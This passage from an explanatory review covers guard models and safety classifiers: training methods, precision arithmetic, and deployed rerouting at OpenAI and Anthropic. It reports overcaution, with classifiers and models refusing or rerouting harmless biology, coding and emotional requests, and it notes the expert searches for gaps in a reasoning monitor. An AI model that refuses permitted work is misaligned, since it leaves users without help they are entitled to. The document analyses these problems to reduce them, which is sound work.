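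Wu and colleagues warn that real policies may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping, and may need to be broken down before a teacher can use them. If a developer split a policy by category and showed the teacher one part at a time, the pipeline would again need a router.

### Stating what the user wants

Many false alarms and misses come from misreading what a user is trying to do. *Paved with True Intents* tests whether guard models become more accurate when they have to state the user's aim before judging the request. Annotators labelled 1,275 difficult requests safe or harmful and described the intent behind each in one sentence. The guard models learned to write both the description and the label.

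The most successful version used reinforcement learning, with

reward = format × label × length × intent

A wrong label makes the whole reward zero. If the label is right, another language model judges whether the stated intent matches the annotator's, and the length term discourages descriptions that are much longer or shorter than the annotator's.

Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 0.749 on five public benchmarks without this training and 0.792 after learning to imitate the annotations. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.818 when the reward covered only the format and the label, and to 0.836 when the reward also covered the intent. Both reinforcement-learning versions had to write an intent, so the last gain comes from rewarding an accurate one. Adding the intent to the reward raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.808 on Aegis 2.0.

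Preference training gave weaker evidence. The model learned to prefer the annotator's intent and label to an alternative with a wrong label. The run selected on validation data scored 0.812, but the average over ten runs was 0.795, barely above the 0.792 from imitation alone.

A correct description of the intent doesn't guarantee a correct label. Reinforcement learning fixed 71 false alarms that the imitation-trained model had made on ToxicChat. In six of them, that model had already described the intent in much the same words as the reinforcement-trained model but still labelled the request harmful. The model that judged intents was also imperfect, agreeing with an expert on 74% of a sample, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

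Every label in the experiment was either safe or harmful, so the results cover only false alarms and misses. A stated intent might also reduce truncation, though the experiment didn't test this. In the invented message about the pills, the intent "has been selling pain pills and now wants to overdose" includes both harms, whereas the label "illicit" leaves out the overdose, which is more urgent.

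For some requests, such as the one about the sister, assigning a single intent would be a guess. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) takes an approach that seems better suited to such cases. It trains a small reasoning model, SEAR-1.5B, to explore risky interpretations of a request and still arrive at a safe answer. The reasoning and the final answer receive separate rewards, so the model can consider a dangerous reading without having to refuse. The paper reports less over-refusal than with standard safety training.

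### Pairing harms with harmless lookalikes

A router or a chat model that reacts to alarming words may do well on a test where only harmful requests contain them. Training on pairs of similarly worded requests, only one of which is harmful, makes that shortcut unreliable.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small guard models from the company Astroware AI, trained on data generated from a policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmful requests and harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose. The policy lists in advance the harmless subjects most likely to be confused with harmful ones. For arson, these include fire investigation, where a legitimate user might well mention an accelerant or an ignition point.

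The generator writes each request for a known subcategory, so nobody has to classify it afterwards. The developers still use another model to check the text against the policy, because a generated request can fail to match its label. They also keep both halves of a pair, and all their translations, in the same part of the dataset. Otherwise the test set could include examples closely related to those used in training.

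The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best other guard model tested. It missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed many of its errors and attributed only 3% of the false alarms to the benchmark's label, so nearly all the rest were real mistakes. The main results don't include a version trained without pairs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using them.

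Even with pairing, the smaller model flagged 22% of harmless requests in English, 63% in Southeast Asian languages and 69% in Indic languages on a multilingual benchmark. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the high rates to limited training coverage in those languages.

An experiment on a chat model gives better evidence about the pairs themselves. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. They first trained it on refusals alone. One version's refusal rate on the targeted requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2%, which tests on harmful requests alone would not have shown.

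They then added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful training requests and tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 507 (32.9%) | 1,414 (91.9%) |
| With harmless counterparts | 64 (4.2%) | 1,350 (87.7%) |

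The counterparts prevented 443 wrong refusals, but the model also refused 64 fewer harmful requests. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how the developer weighs the two errors, as in the cost formula. The experiment covers one topic and one main model, with one random seed.

The chat model wrote its own training responses, and a guard model, WildGuard, checked whether each refusal was actually a refusal. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced harmless-request answers from an outside dataset with answers written by Qwen3-8B and checked by WildGuard. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly.

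Filtering refusals can also leave gaps in the training data. When Qwen3-8B had only one attempt at refusing each harmful request, it produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of them (19.9%). Dropping those requests would remove what may be the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. The strict filter in STAR-1 could have left similar gaps.

Pairing mainly addresses false alarms close to a category's boundary. It does little about cross-category errors, because each pair contrasts a harmful request with a harmless one. A developer could also pair two harmful requests that a router often confuses, such as a question about selling pills and one about overdosing on them. Truncation also remains, because each *HaloGuard 1.0* training example has one primary label, although the finished model can return several.

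### Changing the policy during training

Some guard models have the policy in their prompts but make little use of it. If every training example contains the same policy, the model can memorise the categories and ignore the policy text. The problem appears when a developer changes the policy or uses the guard model as a router for a different policy.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, address this by varying the policy from one training example to the next. They use two kinds of change:

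- *Category deletion* removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the request is harmful, at least one category that it violates stays in the policy.
- *Guideline editing* uses a language model to rewrite or add a rule so that a request that was previously allowed now breaks the policy. The correct label changes from safe to unsafe.

Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters on a general safety policy, then tested it on that policy and on an unfamiliar one about financial services. The table gives F1 scores.

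| Version | Safe/unsafe, familiar policy | Category, familiar policy | Safe/unsafe, unfamiliar policy | Category, unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Trained on a fixed policy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Trained on varied policies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The model trained on a fixed policy could still detect many violations of the financial policy, but it almost never named the right category. It had probably learned what each category number meant in the original list and kept using those meanings.

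This is direct evidence that changing the training can reduce cross-category errors, although 0.39 is still low. ShieldGemma-9B, a much larger guard model without this training, reached 0.62 on the same test. The method matters most for developers who use a small guard model as a router. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, which labelled requests for STAR-1, hasn't specialised in one safety policy in the same way.

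The best result required both kinds of change. With guideline editing alone, the model labelled every text in the financial test unsafe. With category deletion alone, its safe/unsafe F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.83 for the combination. Duplicating the original examples gave 0.67, so the larger dataset doesn't explain the improvement.

Guideline editing only turns safe requests into unsafe ones, because Liu and colleagues considered the opposite change too error-prone to automate. This one-way editing may encourage false alarms. On the financial policy, the combined method found 78% of violations, up from 55% with the fixed policy, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 99% to 90%. The category scores allow several labels per request, but Liu and colleagues don't separately report how often the model found all of a request's labels, so the effect on truncation is unknown.

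### What the methods cost

Three of the methods in this table come from experiments with chat models. The other three come from experiments with guard models, whose scores don't show how a chat model trained on their labels would respond.

| Method | Type of model | Cost of training | Cost of handling a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions (Yuan and colleagues) | Chat | Two reward scores for each sampled response | No policy in the prompt |
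| PolicyAlign (Wu and colleagues) | Chat | About 10 GPU-hours for a 7B model and 16 for a 14B model | No policy in the prompt |
| Boundary pairs (López-Ávila and colleagues) | Chat | Up to 12 passes through the data on one GPU, plus repeated attempts to generate refusals | No policy in the prompt |
| Stated intent (*Paved with True Intents*) | Guard | 1,724 human annotations, and 16 sampled responses per request in reinforcement learning | About 25 milliseconds for the best version |
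| Lookalikes for each subcategory (*HaloGuard 1.0*) | Guard | 16 GPU-hours for the 0.8B model and 62 for the 4B model, plus generating about 1.26 million examples | No policy in the prompt, but long messages need several passes |
| Varied policies (Liu and colleagues) | Guard | Five passes through 48,192 examples, plus a language model to edit the policies | The whole policy in every prompt |

The GPU-hours are for different hardware and exclude much of the data preparation, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Training a small model is cheap in all these experiments. Writing a policy with 2,940 subcategories, or paying people to describe users' intentions, may well cost more than the computation.

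Over-refusal is harder to compare. On XSTest, Wu and colleagues counted full answers while López-Ávila and colleagues counted refusals, so a partial answer could count against a model in the first study but not in the second. The two studies also used different models as judges. The guard-model studies count harmless requests that the guard flags, which become refusals only if the developer blocks them.

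Some versions also take longer to respond. The fastest intent-based guard needed about 5 milliseconds per request, compared with 25 for the most accurate one, which writes out its reasoning first. The extra 20 milliseconds hardly matter when labelling a training set, but a live product would add them to every message.

A guard model also needs more computation if it has to process a long policy, such as one built from definitions as detailed as Berlin and Swanda's, each time it classifies a request. A developer who uses the guard only to label training data has to process that text once per training request.

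## Reports from deployed systems that reroute flagged requests

Some products run a classifier on live messages and send the flagged ones to a different model. These classifiers run during use, not training, so reports about them are only indirect evidence about training labels. The reports do show how classifiers behave on ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer harmful requests than most of the controlled tests.

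### ChatGPT's switch for emotional messages

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as explaining that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model designed to handle them with extra care. The router handled each message separately, so a switch was temporary. Turley compared it to the way ChatGPT already sent some conversations to models that spend longer reasoning.

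The Decoder, a news site, reported that users got no notice when ChatGPT switched models and could find out only by asking it which model was active. A reviewer called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness often went to a stricter model. Some users found the rerouting patronising and criticised OpenAI for not explaining when and why it happened.

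Users also seem to have found a separate model for messages that might be asking for something illegal. If they were right, the router sorted risky messages by type, and an error could have sent a distressed person's message to the model meant for possibly illegal requests. Turley didn't mention a second model in the statement, so the evidence for it comes from users' own tests.

Whether the switches were mistakes depends on which messages OpenAI meant to reroute. OpenAI first presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic. A message about a dead pet fits the broader description but probably not the narrower one. A user who had heard only about acute distress would think the router had made a mistake when it had done what OpenAI intended.

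### Why most flags for a rare problem are wrong

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 100 in every million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (Both rates are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures.)

| Messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
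|---|---|---|---|
| With possible signs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Without | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or 0.9%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of messages with possible signs, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 messages would raise precision only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

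OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain suicidal thoughts or intent. The same assumed classifier would be right in a somewhat larger share of its flags for these, but still only about 4%.

These prevalence estimates also come from imperfect detection. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the reported numbers significantly. If the true share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were half the estimate, precision would also fall by about half.

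If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a person who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Such a classifier could therefore annoy most regular users.

The router makes about 111 needless switches for each message it correctly catches. This may still be reasonable if a needless switch only makes a reply slightly more cautious, since the correct switches give people in a mental health crisis a better answer. But the same flags would make very poor training labels. If a developer filed every flagged message under "psychosis or mania", more than 99% of the examples in that category would be misclassified.

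A second check can raise precision. Suppose a slower model reviews the 10,089 flagged messages and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so precision rises to 14%. The gain would be smaller if the slower model tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Suspected cyber risk in OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity check for a coding model released in February 2026. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A reasoning model then checks whether the content belongs to a category in OpenAI's list of cyber threats. The most important categories are low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. OpenAI uses the results for several purposes, including sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

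OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. It could come from a programmer who wants to fix the vulnerabilities or an attacker who wants to exploit them, and the wording would be the same. OpenAI therefore gathers information about the user, by letting security professionals verify their identity and apply for fuller access.

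OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand.

| Text checked | Share of risky examples flagged (recall) | Share of flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flags on responses were wrong. OpenAI accepts low precision to catch more dangerous requests, and acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes block low-risk work.

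These rates don't carry over to everyday use. The test was full of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so ordinary harmless requests should be easier to recognise. But risky requests are much rarer in everyday traffic, which lowers precision.

The test also counts high-risk dual use and harmful actions together, so mistaking one for the other doesn't lower the score. In training, however, the model learns to give safe completions for high-risk dual-use requests but to refuse or de-escalate requests for harmful actions.

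A week after the launch, a subscriber posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the forum Hacker News. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become slower and felt different that afternoon, so the subscriber turned on the logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. The log entry shows which model replied but not why, which isn't enough to confirm that a cyber classifier caused the switch.

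OpenAI warned at launch that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its policies and classifiers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, also says the checks may occasionally flag legitimate security work, though OpenAI expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Neither document gives an estimate of how many users OpenAI has wrongly flagged.

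Users on OpenAI's developer forum have also complained about warnings for "cyber abuse". In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying customer denies doing anything that could reasonably count as abuse and asks which request caused the warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user who builds ordinary business software also complains about the missing details. This user found several similar posts but concedes that an outsider can't judge the individual cases.

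According to OpenAI's help page, when a request to GPT-5.6 is flagged, an extra automated check may delay the response, and the user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. Codex doesn't switch to that model without telling the user. OpenAI adds that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken its rules.

Many recent flags on an account can also trigger extra checks on all its requests to the stronger GPT-5.6 models for a while, even those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. So when a user reports a check on an innocent question, the user's earlier requests may have caused it, rather than the question itself.

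### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar arrangement. Its announcement describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

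The 5% includes both dangerous requests that the classifiers were right to flag and harmless ones that Anthropic deliberately rerouted, so it isn't an error rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the second group a "safety margin". A request in the margin is probably harmless, but Anthropic diverts it anyway to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous one.

The margin was especially wide in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If a student's question about cell division was rerouted to Opus 4.8, the classifier was working as intended, even though the question was harmless. Avoiding this would have required a narrower policy, not just a more accurate classifier.

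Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but to block a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It doesn't intend to block benign work, such as debugging and installing security patches, and says any such blocks are likely false positives.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects results from independent evaluators whose tests of Fable 5 triggered its safeguards. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. The fallback rate was about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered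 the questions it refused and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

Researchers objected more strongly to safeguards that users couldn't see, which covered a narrow range of work on developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He criticised the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research.

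Anthropic reversed the decision within days of the launch. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and produce very few false positives. It called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests on these subjects would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. The change also made false alarms easier to report, because with hidden safeguards a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was too hard for the model or a classifier had intervened.

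Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in mid-June because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a new cyber classifier. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *False Positives*, an article on the trade site *it-daily*, reports that programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed especially affected. In some cases, Fable 5 switched to Opus before looking for unused lines of code.

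In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The 85% drop suggests that most of the earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. It could also partly reflect the new classifier missing more requests that it should flag. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give a miss rate.

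The category assigned to a flagged request now affects which model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A biology question misclassified as cybersecurity would therefore get an answer from the older model. The category can also affect billing. Customers pay for a request that a biology classifier blocks before any output appears, but not for one that a cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. Anthropic explains that it charges for the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

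A single wrong flag can also affect later messages, because the conversation stays on the fallback model by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. For all these models, the classifiers also check files, search results and other material that the model reads, so text that someone else wrote may cause a switch after a user asks a harmless question.

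### Why complaints are mostly about false alarms

Anthropic acknowledged in a statement about access to Fable 5 that many users find the model's safeguards too broad. Complaints like these show that false alarms happen, but they don't reliably show how often a classifier makes each kind of error.

Users are more likely to report false alarms than misses, because a false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, while a miss looks like an ordinary reply. Someone who gets help with a cyberattack won't report it, and someone whose indirect mention of suicide gets a cheerful answer may not realise that the system should have responded differently. Cross-category errors are also hard to notice, because a user whose harmful request is flagged under the wrong category still sees it rerouted or refused and may never learn which category caused this.

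Suppose 1% of the wrongly flagged messages in the earlier example led to a public complaint, and none of the missed ones did. There would be about 100 complaints, all about false alarms, even though the classifier had also missed one in ten of the messages it was meant to catch.

If the developer makes the classifier less sensitive, the false-alarm rate might fall from 1% to 0.1% and recall from 90% to 45%. Complaints would then drop from 100 to 10, but misses would rise from 10 to 55. The classifier would seem to have improved to a developer who looked only at complaints.

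Users' complaints are unlikely to reveal content that a monitor should have blocked but didn't, so finding these misses usually requires a deliberate search. OpenAI had experts search for misses by GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning monitor. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports, of which OpenAI confirmed 132 as misses after at least two expert labellers agreed. The confirmed reports show that the monitor had gaps, but they don't give a miss rate, because the experts chose their examples to expose failures.

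The benchmark results for Fable 5 cover every task, not only the ones that annoyed the evaluators, so they avoid one source of bias. But the benchmark tasks included far more advanced science than most people's conversations do, so the fallback rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figure for users' sessions.

A product that starts clearly telling users when it reroutes their requests may also get more complaints without making more mistakes, because false alarms become easier to report. Users rarely publish the whole conversation, so it is hard for anyone else to check whether the classifier was wrong.

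### When flagged messages could affect training

A wrong flag in a live product could affect a later model if the developer reused the conversation for training. This would happen most directly if the developer added flagged messages to the training set and used the classifier's categories to choose the rules for each one. Any false alarms and wrong categories left uncorrected would then become training errors, and requests the classifier missed would be left out of the set.

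Replies to rerouted requests could also cause problems in later training. If a stricter model gave a guarded answer to a harmless question and the developer saved that answer as a good example, the next model would learn to be guarded with similar questions.

Flagged conversations could also affect training less directly if a developer retrained the classifier on them and then used it to label training requests, as Mu and colleagues did with a moderation model. This could reduce errors if people reviewed the conversations first, because a confirmed false alarm is a useful example of a harmless request that looks dangerous. Without that review, the classifier's wrong labels would be treated as correct when it was retrained.

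In the documents discussed here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports training a chat model on live traffic labelled in this way. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days. It says it won't use this data to train new Claude models, but will use it to detect attacks and to find and reduce false positives. It also uses customers' reports of wrong blocks to narrow the safeguards. For the August update, it used the revised rules to write new training data for the biology classifier. The announcement doesn't mention using flagged conversations.

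OpenAI describes a closer connection between its live classifiers and its training. It uses the same list of cyber threats to train its models and to build its monitoring system, so a badly drawn category could cause errors in both. Its tests of whether a model follows the cyber policy include real conversations that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI keeps these test examples separate from the training data, but they can still influence training if the company uses the scores to decide what to change. The tests also include synthetic requests and examples chosen by grouping similar conversations, which give OpenAI a chance to find kinds of request that the classifier overlooks.
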